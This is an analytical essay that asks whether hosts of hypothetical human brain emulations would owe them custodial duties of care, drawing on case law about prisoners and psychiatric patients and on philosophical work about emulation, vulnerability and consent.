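# State duties of care toward detainees and involuntary patients as a model for the duties of emulation hosts

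## Brain emulations, their hosts and the law of custody

A whole-brain emulation is a software model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's mental life if such models can be conscious. Nobody has built one. If somebody does, whoever controls the computers it runs on (the host, which might be a company, a laboratory or a single person) will decide whether it runs, how fast, and what it experiences. Prisoners and involuntary psychiatric patients are in a roughly similar position, because they depend for food, safety and medical care on a custodian, the state body or private operator that holds them. Human rights courts, which have dealt with such cases for decades, require the custodian to protect these people and expect it to explain what happened when one of them dies or is found injured.

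No court has yet heard a case involving an emulation, and no scholar seems to have compared emulations with prisoners in detail. Where this report applies the law on prisoners to emulations without naming a source, it is therefore reasoning by analogy, and the analogy may fail at some points.

### What an emulation is, and how far the work has got

The usual definition of a brain emulation comes from Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), and Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) quotes it in full. An emulation is a software model of a particular brain's physiology, built from a detailed scan of the brain's structure. The model must be so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". It must therefore do what the brain does through the same internal causes.

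That second condition separates an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

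Building an emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a working model that combines them. So far the work is well advanced only in very small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps exist for that worm, which has some 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse, the junction between two neurons, is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. This sample is 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

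In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It doesn't control the legs directly; a handful of its neurons send commands like "forward" or "turn" to movement controllers that could already walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a reply posted about two weeks later, objects that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Andregg has nonetheless called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in M2now's *Flies In The Machine*,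 and the company hopes to move on to a mouse and eventually to human scale.

A later experiment included the control that the Eon video lacked. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons, to a simulated body through two fixed rules, without any training. Walking among obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18%. So the wiring accounts for much of the behaviour, at least for finding a smell. But the neuron that triggers a fly's escape take-off failed to drive the motor neuron below it, because that link is partly electrical in the living animal and the connectome lacks the electrical part. The signal got through once the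 researchers added the link by hand.

By September hobbyists were connecting fly connectomes to video games, and at least one onlooker worried that someone was torturing a virtual insect. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

Size is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But they derived the model from MRI scans, which are far too coarse to show synapses. The program computes individual connections as they are needed, and these don't reproduce any particular person's synapses. A Stanford project is even further from Sandberg's definition of emulation, although its organisers speak of a "digital twin"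 of the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people. The model would learn to predict their pooled brain activity, which makes it closer to a simulation than to an emulation of any one person.

A short companion to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and it places a human project, costing more than $10 billion, "about a decade or more" away. These dates are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

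### What a host could do

An emulation would consist of a program and its data, and whoever controls the machine controls both. A host could:

- pause the emulation for a second or for ten years, then start it again where it stopped;
- run it slower or faster than a biological brain;
- copy it, so that several instances (running copies) exist at once and remember the same past;
- edit it, changing its memories, moods or character;
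- save a snapshot, meaning a record of its complete state at one moment, and later restart it from there without anything it has lived through since;
- delete it, along with every snapshot;
- decide everything it sees, hears and feels, because all its senses are inputs that the host supplies.

Most of this list is in the literature. Sandberg pointed out that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it illicitly without detection. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whom Chomanski also quotes, wrote in 2015 of "godlike powers" over a simulated being, such as adjusting its psychology, sending disasters, resurrecting the dead and going back to a save point. The ability to pause an emulation or change its speed follows from how programs run.

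A host could easily change an emulation's file, but changing one belief and leaving the rest of the mind intact would require knowing how brains store beliefs, which nobody does. Much of the appeal of emulation is that it might copy a brain without that knowledge. Hosts could probably make clumsy edits long before precise ones.

A prison governor has weak versions of some of these powers, such as control over what a prisoner sees and whom he meets, but cannot duplicate a prisoner or restore him to an earlier state. Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence to that of a very small child, except that it might last for the emulation's whole existence.

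The power over speed calls for a separate measure of time. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it:

subjective time = clock time × running speed

Suppose an emulation runs at 100 times the speed of a biological brain, and a fault cuts off its sight and hearing just after the staff leave at six on Friday evening. They return at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later. For the emulation that is 6,200 hours, or more than eight months.

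### The premise that an emulation is a person

A host has moral duties to an emulation of a human being only if the emulation is a conscious person with interests of its own. If it is not, the host may still owe something to the person whose brain was scanned.

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) gives reasons to doubt that emulations would be conscious. The paper disputes hopes that emulation will lead to superintelligence or immortality, but its argument also bears on hosts' duties. Two of the three theories of consciousness it considers define consciousness by what a mental state does. According to the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when another thought is about it. According to the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other mental processes at once. Software could in principle meet either condition. The third, the biological theory,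 ties consciousness to the specific machinery of neurons, with its constant exchange between electrical and chemical signals. If that theory is right, an emulation on ordinary computers might behave exactly like the original person and feel nothing.

Mandelbaum adds that a wiring diagram omits the brain's chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons behave, and a drug can make someone calm or excited, probably without altering any connections. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore lack moods and desires, and a being with no desires or feelings seems unable to have interests.

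The point about chemistry seems easier to answer. On Sandberg's definition, a model that leaves out something the mind depends on is an unfinished emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues already grade models partly on these chemical signals. Including them makes emulation harder, possibly much harder. The biological theory is a more serious objection because no amount of added detail in the software would answer it. But Mandelbaum claims only that the theory is "still very much alive", not that it is true.

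That leaves the premise open, which is enough to make the conditional question worth asking. Chomanski asks it without settling the dispute, assuming only that emulation has a high enough chance of success to merit serious ethical reflection. There is also a practical reason to ask it before the dispute is settled. Many custodial duties depend on records, such as who entered a cell and when a nurse last looked in. If a host waited for philosophers to agree about consciousness before deciding what to log, it would have no logs for the years in dispute.

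### The courts and their vocabulary

Most of the relevant law comes from three international bodies. The European Court of Human Rights hears individuals' complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decides cases under the American Convention against the Latin American and Caribbean states that accept its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee is a panel of 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a worldwide treaty. Its conclusions on individual complaints carry authority but do not bind states as a court judgment would.

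The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry that does not bind the judges, starts from the principle that the Convention "does not stop at the prison gate". Prisoners lose their liberty but keep their other rights, including freedom from ill-treatment, respect for family life and correspondence, free expression, religious practice and access to a lawyer. The authorities may restrict these other rights if they give a good enough reason, which will often be security. The Court said in *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), a case about whether prisoners may vote, that a conviction alone does not justify a restriction. The same principles can extend to people in police stations, immigration detention and psychiatric institutions, most of whom have not been convicted of anything. The UN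 Committee similarly holds that detainees enjoy every right in the Covenant, subject to the restrictions that are unavoidable in a closed environment.

Lawyers divide a state's duties under these treaties into negative obligations, which are duties to refrain from something, and positive obligations, which are duties to act. For example, guards must not beat a prisoner, but they must also step in when a cellmate beats him, and the prison must feed him and fetch a doctor when he falls ill. Positive obligations matter a great deal in custody because confinement stops the prisoner from looking after himself. The Inter-American Court calls the state the guarantor of the rights of the people it holds.

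Positive duties would matter at least as much for an emulation as for a detainee or involuntary patient. A host with only negative duties would have to refrain from tormenting or deleting its emulation, but would not have to keep backups, replace a failing disk, keep out intruders or provide anyone to talk to. An emulation cannot pay for its own electricity without its host's cooperation, so a host could obey every prohibition and still let it perish.

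These treaties bind states, which complicates any transfer of their duties to emulation hosts. When a guard in a privately run prison beats an inmate, the inmate's complaint to the European Court of Human Rights is against the state, not the company. The first hosts may well be companies, and national law would then have to impose the duties on them.

Would the host of a human emulation owe it positive duties comparable to those a custodian owes a detainee? If the emulation came to harm on the host's machines, should the law presume the host responsible unless the host could give a satisfactory and convincing explanation, as courts do with the state when a prisoner dies in a cell?

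## Why control over a person creates a duty to protect them

In England and most American states, a bystander may legally watch a stranger drown if he did nothing to put the stranger in danger, but a prison officer may not watch a prisoner drown. Courts have explained the difference in three ways. Some say that the state took away the prisoner's power to look after himself. Some say that the state's control over nearly everything in his life is enough, however that control arose. Others point to a person's vulnerability and the responsibility an institution takes on by admitting them. All three explanations usually apply to a prisoner, so judges rarely have to choose between them. With an emulation, only some of them could apply, because hosts might acquire emulations in very different ways.

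Suppose a company runs the emulation of a customer who asked and paid for it. A laboratory has built another emulation from a scan of a dead donor's brain, and a data centre holds a stored copy of a third that it received when another host went bankrupt. Whether each host owes its emulation protection depends on which explanation of the duty is right.

### Taking away a person's power to look after themselves

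American judges have developed this explanation furthest, starting with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976). J. W. Gamble, a Texas prisoner, hurt his back in 1973 when a bale of cotton fell on him during prison work. Medical staff saw him 17 times in three months and gave him painkillers, muscle relaxants and rest. He said he was still in too much pain to work, and a disciplinary committee put him in solitary confinement for refusing. When he then reported chest pains and blackouts, more than 11 hours passed before anyone examined him.

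In Estelle v. Gamble (1976), the US Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. It reasoned that an inmate "must rely on prison authorities to treat his medical needs", which go unmet if the authorities fail to act. The prisoner, Gamble, lost his claim against the prison doctor because failing to order an X-ray was at most malpractice. The Court sent his claims against the warden and the director of prisons back to a lower court.

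The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) extended the duty to people who have committed no crime. Nicholas Romeo, 33, had a profound intellectual disability and could not speak. He lived with his parents until his father died and his mother, unable to cope, asked a court to commit him to a Pennsylvania state institution. She later alleged that he had suffered at least 63 injuries there in a little over two years, some caused by his own violence and some by other residents.

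Pennsylvania conceded that it owed Romeo food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The Court held that the state also owed him reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and whatever training those two required. It reasoned that if unsafe conditions are unlawful for convicts, they must be unlawful for people whom the state may not punish at all. It also held that courts must presume a qualified professional's decision is valid unless it departs so far from accepted practice that it cannot really have been based on professional judgement.

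The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) shows how narrow the basis for the duty is. Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Wisconsin. County officials first heard in January 1982 that the father was hitting him. A year later a hospital treated the boy for bruises, and a juvenile court briefly placed him in the hospital's care, but the county's experts found too little evidence to keep him and he went home. A caseworker then visited about once a month. She saw suspicious injuries to his head, wrote them down and did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, into a coma that left him with severe brain damage.

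The Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. It reasoned that a state's duty to protect someone arises from "the limitation which it has imposed on his freedom to act", and that the county had not limited Joshua's freedom. The county had known about the danger and had said it would help, but the majority thought neither fact relevant. In the majority's view, returning Joshua to his father had left him no worse off than if the county had never stepped in.

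On this reasoning, a host would have this kind of duty only if its own actions had taken away the emulation's ability to help itself. Knowing that the emulation was in danger and promising to help would not be enough. However, the majority left open the possibility that the county had acquired a duty under tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, by volunteering to protect Joshua. Tort law binds companies as well as governments.

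In his dissent, Justice Brennan gave a broader version of the idea that suits emulations better. He pointed out that Romeo had been unable to look after himself long before Pennsylvania took him in. In Brennan's view, the commitment mattered because it cut Romeo off from other people who might have helped. Brennan argued that Wisconsin had done something similar to Joshua by sending every report of abuse to a single county department. Neighbours, doctors and police officers all passed on what they knew and had reason to think the department would deal with it. A host that encrypted an emulation's files and gave it no way to contact anyone outside would cut off help in the same way, even if the emulation had never been independent.

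Brennan's view did not prevail in the United States, but the result in *DeShaney* depended partly on the wording of the US Constitution, which the majority read as a limit on government rather than a guarantee of safety. In *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result on comparable facts. A local authority had known for more than four years that parents were severely neglecting and abusing their four children at home, and the Court held the state responsible for failing to protect them.

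### Control, however it arose

In *Neira Alegría v. Peru* (1995), the Inter-American Court reasoned that the state is the guarantor of prisoners' rights because it is responsible for places of detention. The case concerned three prisoners who vanished when the navy blew up their cell block during a riot. Later judgments add that custody stops people from meeting basic needs they would otherwise meet themselves. This resembles the U.S. reasoning, but the Inter-American Court does not ask whether the state has left the person worse off than before.

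The duty also applies outside prisons. In *Case of Guachalá Chimbo et al. v. Ecuador* (2021), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Ecuador responsible after Luis Eduardo Guachalá Chimbo, a man with a mental disability who had not been arrested or accused of a crime, disappeared from a public psychiatric hospital in Quito.

General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee's official interpretation of the right to life, states in paragraph 25 that governments owe a heightened duty of care to the people they detain, because they assume responsibility for those people's lives and bodily integrity. The duty includes medical care, regular health checks, protection from other prisoners and suicide prevention. It also applies in private prisons that the state authorises. A lack of money does not excuse a state from this duty. That rule would matter for a host that was short of money,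 since its easiest way to save would be to slow its emulations down or pause them.

The Committee then extends the heightened duty to people in other state-run places that restrict liberty, including psychiatric hospitals, army camps, refugee camps and orphanages. The orphanage is the most useful example for emulations because the duty applies even though the state did not cause the parents' deaths and the child would probably be worse off without the orphanage. In *DeShaney*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say whether the state would owe a constitutional duty even to a child it had placed in a foster home. For the Committee, it is enough that the child lives in a state-run institution that restricts the child's liberty.

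All three hosts have plenty of control, but control can't fully explain the duty. An anaesthetist controls an unconscious patient more thoroughly than any prison governor controls a prisoner, yet courts normally treat the anaesthetist's fatal mistake as ordinary negligence, without invoking any special duty of custodians. It may also matter who has the control. The Inter-American Court and the UN Committee were writing about states, which hold people by public authority. A company that keeps an emulation on its servers has the same practical power without that authority, so somebody would have to argue that the power is what matters. The orphanage example helps with that argument but doesn't settle it.

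### Responsibility for a vulnerable person

The anaesthetist's case and the prison governor's seem to differ in more than the amount of control. British judges tried to explain how in the UK Supreme Court case *Rabone and another (Appellants) v Pennine Care NHS Trust (Respondent)* (2012).

Melanie Rabone, aged 24, voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward in April 2005 after a serious suicide attempt. Staff had written in her notes that she should be assessed for compulsory detention if she tried to leave. On 19 April the hospital let her go home for two days, although her parents were worried, and it planned no support beyond their care. She killed herself the next day.

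Melanie's parents argued that the hospital had breached its operational duty, which is to take reasonable steps to protect a particular person from a real and immediate risk that the authorities knew of or should have known of. Courts had already applied this duty to prisoners, detained patients and army conscripts. As *Rabone and four unresolved problems in mental health law* observes, these people were all largely under the state's control, most of them against their will. Melanie was not in hospital against her will, so the question was whether the duty covered her, as it did them, or whether she counted as an ordinary hospital patient. The duty does not cover ordinary patients' deaths through what one judge had called "casual acts of negligence".

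The judges unanimously held that the state owed Melanie the same duty it owes detainees. *Case Comment* (Sjøvoll, 2012) sets out the considerations Lord Dyson drew from the European Court's decisions: whether the state has assumed responsibility for the person's welfare, how vulnerable the person is, and what kind of risk they face. A person may be vulnerable enough for the duty to apply on that ground alone. Melanie was extremely vulnerable, the hospital had taken responsibility for her, and she was under its control. Its staff could have detained her if she had insisted on leaving. Lord Dyson concluded that the difference between her position and a detained patient's was one of form, not substance. The European Court has since confirmed that the duty can extend to voluntary psychiatric patients (*Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal*, 2019).

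Lord Dyson doubted how voluntary a voluntary patient really is, since some agree to treatment only because they expect to be compelled if they refuse. An emulation with nowhere else to run might agree to its host's terms for much the same reason.

The other part of Lord Dyson's reasoning helps the host. He contrasted Melanie with a patient who has surgery. The hospital admitted Melanie to protect her from suicide, and her illness probably impaired her ability to decide rationally whether to end her life. The surgical patient has weighed the risk of death, accepted it, and could have refused the operation. An emulated adult might be clear-headed, and a host's lawyer would argue that it resembles the surgical patient.

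The comparison works for the decision to undergo emulation. It works much less well once the emulation is running and can't choose to avoid its host. A clear-headed person can still be vulnerable if they depend on someone else for everything they need. *Rabone* was not about that kind of vulnerability, so the argument needs an account of it.

### How vulnerable an emulation would be

Chomanski takes such an account from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. A person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if and only if:

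- B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish;
- B can get it only from A;
- A has the discretion to withhold it.

Under the strict definition, a person is either vulnerable or not. Chomanski therefore treats it as the extreme case and makes each condition a matter of degree. B becomes less vulnerable as more independent suppliers become available, as the thing B needs becomes less important, and as rules take away A's freedom to refuse.

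Chomanski applies this scale to emulations but gives no numbers. The scores below are rough judgements from 1 to 3, where 3 means most vulnerable.

| Person | Lack of other suppliers | Importance of the need | Custodian's discretion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | 2: family, lawyers and charities can provide a little | 3: food, safety, medical care | 2: the law sets limits, but much happens out of sight | 7 |
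| Psychiatric inpatient | 2: visitors can help and a transfer is possible | 3: the same, often with protection from self-harm | 2: courts defer to clinicians | 7 |
| Intensive-care patient | 3: nobody else could take over within minutes | 3: breathing and circulation | 1: law, colleagues and relatives all restrict it | 7 |
| Emulation with a single host | 3: nobody else has a copy | 3: its existence and everything it senses | 3: no law deals with emulations yet | 9 |

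The totals shouldn't bear much weight, since the three columns may not matter equally. But an intensive care patient is as badly off as the emulation on suppliers and on need, and scores lower only because doctors have so little freedom to withhold treatment. This may be why people don't generally find intensive care sinister, and why ordinary negligence law handles it fairly well. It also suggests that a legislature could make emulations less vulnerable without new technology, by restricting what hosts may refuse to provide.

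The scale also leaves out duration. Most people leave intensive care within days or weeks, whereas an emulation's dependence might never end.

Adding suppliers would also help. A second host with a backup could restart the emulation if the first host failed it, provided that the two were independent and not, for example, subsidiaries of one firm. But each additional host with a backup could also run it in secret, edit it or torment it. A second hospital on standby poses no such risk to an intensive-care patient, because it could not do anything to the patient from a distance. Vrousalis's definition measures dependence and does not take into account how many people could do harm. Chomanski would prefer that emulations pay competing agencies to protect them, but this proposal raises questions of enforcement.

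### A company whose customer chose emulation

The company's defence is strongest against the American explanation, because it seized nobody. The US Supreme Court said the duty arises when the state holds a person "against his will", and this customer willingly read the contract, signed it and paid. If the scan destroyed the brain, the customer lost the ability to walk out and buy food, but only through a procedure the customer had requested. The US Constitution would not bind the company anyway, because it is a private firm, but a court hearing a negligence claim might find the same reasoning attractive.

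Consent clearly matters. Chomanski observes that airline passengers put their lives in other people's hands, and that this dependence is unobjectionable partly because they chose it. But while a passenger's consent makes it acceptable for the airline to take her up to 10,000 metres, it does not release the pilot from the duty to land the plane. If anything, the pilot's duty to her begins when she consents, because she did not need him before boarding.

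The customer is worse off than the passenger in at least one way. A flight ends after a few hours, but if the scan destroyed the original brain, the customer would have no body to go back to. Ten years later, the company might have new owners, higher prices and a different view of what it owes. The customer's signature would show that the arrangement began fairly, but the emulation would be just as dependent on the new owners.

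Restraint could also begin later, if the emulation asks the company to transfer it to another host and the company refuses. The company would then be limiting the emulation's freedom to act and holding it against its will, in a fairly ordinary sense of the words. Even the American explanation could support a duty to protect the emulation in that case.

All this assumes that the emulation is the person who signed, which is disputed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. The respondents thought emulation would most likely be the first method to arrive for reviving people preserved with today's techniques. But they disagreed about whether it would really bring the person back, even though they have an interest in believing that it would.

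If an emulation is a new person, it has not consented to anything, and the customer's signature does not bind it, just as a parent's signature does not bind a child for life. Chomanski argues that creating an emulation imposes vulnerability on it without its consent, because it did not exist beforehand to accept or refuse. If the emulation is the same person as the customer, the customer could at least arrange protection by contract before the scan.

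The other explanations don't depend on the identity question. The company controls the emulation whatever the answer, and by taking money to keep somebody running, it has clearly assumed responsibility for them. Melanie Rabone's case suggests that the duty applies even to someone who arrived voluntarily.

### A laboratory that emulates a dead donor

The American explanation has a different problem when applied to the laboratory. The county left Joshua no worse off than if it had done nothing. But the emulation would not exist without the laboratory, so the laboratory could claim that it has taken nothing away and that the emulation ought to be grateful.

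Schwitzgebel and Garza consider almost exactly this claim in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Someone builds a robot with a mind like a human's for $1,000 and keeps it going for $10 a month. After a couple of years, the owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and tells the protesting robot that it should be thankful for the time it had. They compare this with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a child happily until his ninth birthday, then kill him painlessly because they would rather buy a boat. The couple would never have had the child if they had known they must support him to adulthood, so by the robot owner's logic the child has nothing to resent. Nobody accepts that about the child, and it is hard to see why the robot's case should be different if the robot really does have a mind like ours.

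Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creating someone increases what one owes them. An employer's duties seem to them too weak a model in most cases. A parent's duties come closer when the creator shapes a being that could not survive alone. They think the best model for the operator of a simulated world is a god, and they argue that "the obligations of a god" probably include making sure that the world's inhabitants do not suffer needlessly.

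The argument needs some adjustment for a human emulation. On their account, part of a creator's responsibility comes from choosing the new being's characteristics, but the laboratory did not choose the donor's temperament. An emulated adult would also have mature judgement from its first moment, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison with a child less apt. The responsibility that comes from controlling the emulation's world still applies in full. If the emulation is in pain and the laboratory can stop the pain by changing an input, the laboratory can't excuse inaction by saying that the donor's brain was already like that.

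The larger weakness is that a god's obligations are vague. Believers have argued for centuries about why God permits suffering, without agreeing on what God owes anyone. The law on prisons and hospitals is far more specific, down to how often someone should check on a patient, which is a reason to borrow from it even if the argument about gods is convincing.

The laboratory therefore has duties under every explanation except the strict American one. It has complete control over the emulation, and it assumed responsibility when it started it. Under Brennan's reading of *Youngberg*, the laboratory would also have duties if it kept the emulation away from outside help, since Romeo had not been able to fend for himself either. Any permission from the donor might settle whether the laboratory was entitled to use the brain, but if the emulation is a new person, that permission doesn't determine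 how the laboratory must treat that person.

### A data centre left with a stored copy

The data centre acquired the file through another party's bankruptcy. It did not scan anyone, promise the emulation anything or start it running. On the majority's reasoning in DeShaney v. Winnebago County, it would owe the emulation even less than the county owed Joshua DeShaney, because the county was at least dealing with a child who was being hurt. A snapshot that nobody runs feels no pain or boredom. It needs only working storage and protection from deletion.

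The data centre's position changes once it runs the copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that anyone who buys and launches an artificial mind, or adopts one from a previous caretaker, takes on burdens like a creator's. Launch seems the natural point for responsibility to begin, since it turns a file into somebody with needs. The data centre would then be much like an orphanage, which did not cause the child's dependence but now houses the child.

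Before an emulation is launched, the case for a duty to protect it depends on whether other copies exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical beings with the same memories. If one of them dies ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. By the same reasoning, deleting a redundant snapshot might matter little while the emulation runs safely elsewhere, but deleting the last copy would end any chance of the person waking up. That seems enough to support a modest duty to keep the file for a reasonable time and look for a host willing to run it, though this is a moral argument that no court has made.

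Tort law might demand more if the data centre knowingly accepted the file. Suppose the bankrupt host's staff had been looking for somewhere safe to send their emulations, and stopped looking when the data centre agreed to take this one. The data centre could not then justify wiping the disk by saying it had never asked for the job, because the staff had relied on its acceptance. Joshua's neighbours and doctors relied on the county in much the same way when they told it what they knew and left the rest to the caseworker.

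## Whether an emulation on a host's computers is in custody

Melanie Rabone was a voluntary patient, but her hospital owed her the same protection as a detained one, so a host might owe an emulation a custodian's duties without detaining it. Whether the host is detaining it still matters, because Article 5 of the European Convention allows a "deprivation of liberty" only on a short list of grounds. Article 5 also entitles detainees to a prompt court hearing and to release if their detention is unlawful. If merely running an emulation deprives it of liberty, most hosts would be breaking the law however kindly they treated their emulations.

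### Confinement, consent and the state's part in it

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a deprivation of liberty has three elements: confinement in a restricted space for more than a trivial time, the absence of valid consent, and the state's responsibility for the confinement (Clement and Gannon, 2026). The Court applied all three in *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012).

Rusi Stanev had schizophrenia and was living in the community. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Stanev v Bulgaria* (2012), none of his relatives would act as his guardian, so a council official did. In 2002 the official arranged, without consulting Stanev, to place him in a state care home near a remote mountain village about 400 kilometres away. He needed the director's permission to visit the village, and the home kept his identity papers. Once, when he overstayed his leave, the director asked the police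 to find him and staff brought him back.

The Court held that Bulgaria had deprived Stanev of his liberty. His outings made no difference, because the staff decided when he went, where and for how long. His guardian had signed an agreement with the home, but Stanev understood his situation and had made it clear that he wanted to leave. The state was responsible because an official had arranged the placement and a public institution had carried it out.

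Private hosting would meet the last element only if a state had some part in it or had failed to prevent it, a possibility the Court accepted for a private clinic in *Storck v. Germany* (2005). Confinement is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what space an emulation occupies. Its file might stay on one rack in a data centre while the emulation experiences a simulated city or steers a robot around a real one.

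Reading Article 5 to exclude emulations because they have no bodies seems too literal. A judge could read it that way, since it protects physical liberty, as the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) emphasises, and someone with no body arguably has none to lose. But Stanev could walk around the village and still had no way of getting out of the home's reach. An emulation with a borrowed robot is in the same position if its host can switch the robot off whenever it strays.

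### The British test, and why the Supreme Court dropped it

For twelve years British courts used a simpler test. *Cheshire West* (2014) concerned three adults with learning disabilities who lacked the legal capacity to decide where to live. One lived with a foster mother she was devoted to, and had never tried to leave. A majority of the Supreme Court held that all three were deprived of their liberty, however comfortable they were, because they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave.

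Almost any emulation would meet that test. Its host can observe and change everything about it, and it cannot leave unless somebody moves its file.

By 2026 the test also applied to about 400,000 people in health and social care in England and Wales, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026). Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the official guidance so that people without legal capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings, provided they did more than acquiesce. The region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister had the power to do this.

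On 2 June 2026 seven justices unanimously answered yes and overruled *Cheshire West*. Judges must now consider the person's concrete situation and weigh many factors, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. In borderline cases, imprisonment in a cell is a useful comparison. The change took effect at once, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note to judges who handle these cases. The Court identified six errors in the 2014 decision, all of which affect how a judge might treat an emulation.

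| What the 2014 majority got wrong | Effect on an emulation's case |
|---|---|
| It treated control and the lack of freedom to leave as sufficient | The host's total control is evidence of detention but not proof |
| It treated a person's compliance as always irrelevant to confinement | An emulation that has never asked to move has a weaker case |
| It ignored how normal the setting was | The host can say that every emulation lives on somebody's computers |
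| It ignored limits that come from the person's own condition | The need for a computer might be such a limit |
| It discounted the purpose of the restrictions | Keeping somebody alive helps the host; keeping a paying customer doesn't |
| It equated a lack of legal capacity with a lack of consent | A damaged or confused emulation might still be able to consent |

Most of this favours the host. The argument from normality is the weakest, because hosts would decide what is normal for an emulation. If every host refused to let emulations leave, being unable to leave would be normal, but it would still be confinement.

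Consent is likely to matter more. The dispute over *Cheshire West* was about people who cannot make the decision for themselves, whereas an emulated adult might understand its position well and be able to say whether it accepts it. But the UK Supreme Court also held that judges should not infer consent where there is serious doubt about what a vulnerable person really feels. A host able to adjust an emulation's mood would create that doubt, so the emulation's statement that it was content would count for little without some record showing that nobody had tampered with the emulation.

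Nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court because it did not decide the rights of any particular person, as 39 Essex Chambers point out. The ruling may not settle the issue permanently, though, because that court could still consider it through a complaint by somebody in care.

### Whether needing a computer is like needing a ventilator

A host accused of detaining an emulation can best reply that the emulation's own nature keeps it there. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *Ferreira* (2017). Maria Ferreira, who had Down's syndrome, died in a London intensive care unit in 2013 after dislodging her breathing tube. Staff had sedated her and put mittens on her hands. Her sister argued that she had died in state detention, which would have required the coroner to hold the inquest with a jury.

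The court disagreed. Lady Justice Arden wrote that "the root cause of any loss of liberty was her physical condition", not anything the hospital had imposed. Sedation may have been the immediate reason she couldn't leave, but she needed it because she was ill, and the state had not made her ill. Arden distinguished this from a care home that stops a resident with a mental disorder from leaving, because there the staff's actions keep the person in.

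The Supreme Court's 2026 judgment gives this reasoning more authority. The Court objected to the old test partly because the test took no account of people's innate limitations, and so missed "the need for coercion or some externally imposed restrictions".

An emulation needs a computer much as Ferreira needed a ventilator, and no host can remove that need. But the emulation may not need this particular host's computer, and the host's argument depends on treating the two needs as the same. We can distinguish them by imagining that the host removes every obstacle it can, by decrypting the file, handing over the software and letting the emulation contact anyone it likes. If the emulation could then leave, the host had been confining it, but if it still couldn't leave because no other machine in the world can run it, it is confined by its own condition.

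The first human emulations may well depend on specialised hardware that exists in only one building. Their hosts would be like a hospital with the only ventilator in the region, which doesn't imprison its patients by owning it. A host that deliberately designed a file format to work only on its own machines would be more like a hospital that fitted patients with breathing tubes no other hospital could connect. The emulations would need some host in any case, but the host's design choice would be the reason they needed that one.

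*Stanev* supports distinguishing a need for support from a reason to detain. Stanev needed somewhere to live and some help, but the European Court of Human Rights warned that a need for accommodation and social assistance must not lead automatically to detention.

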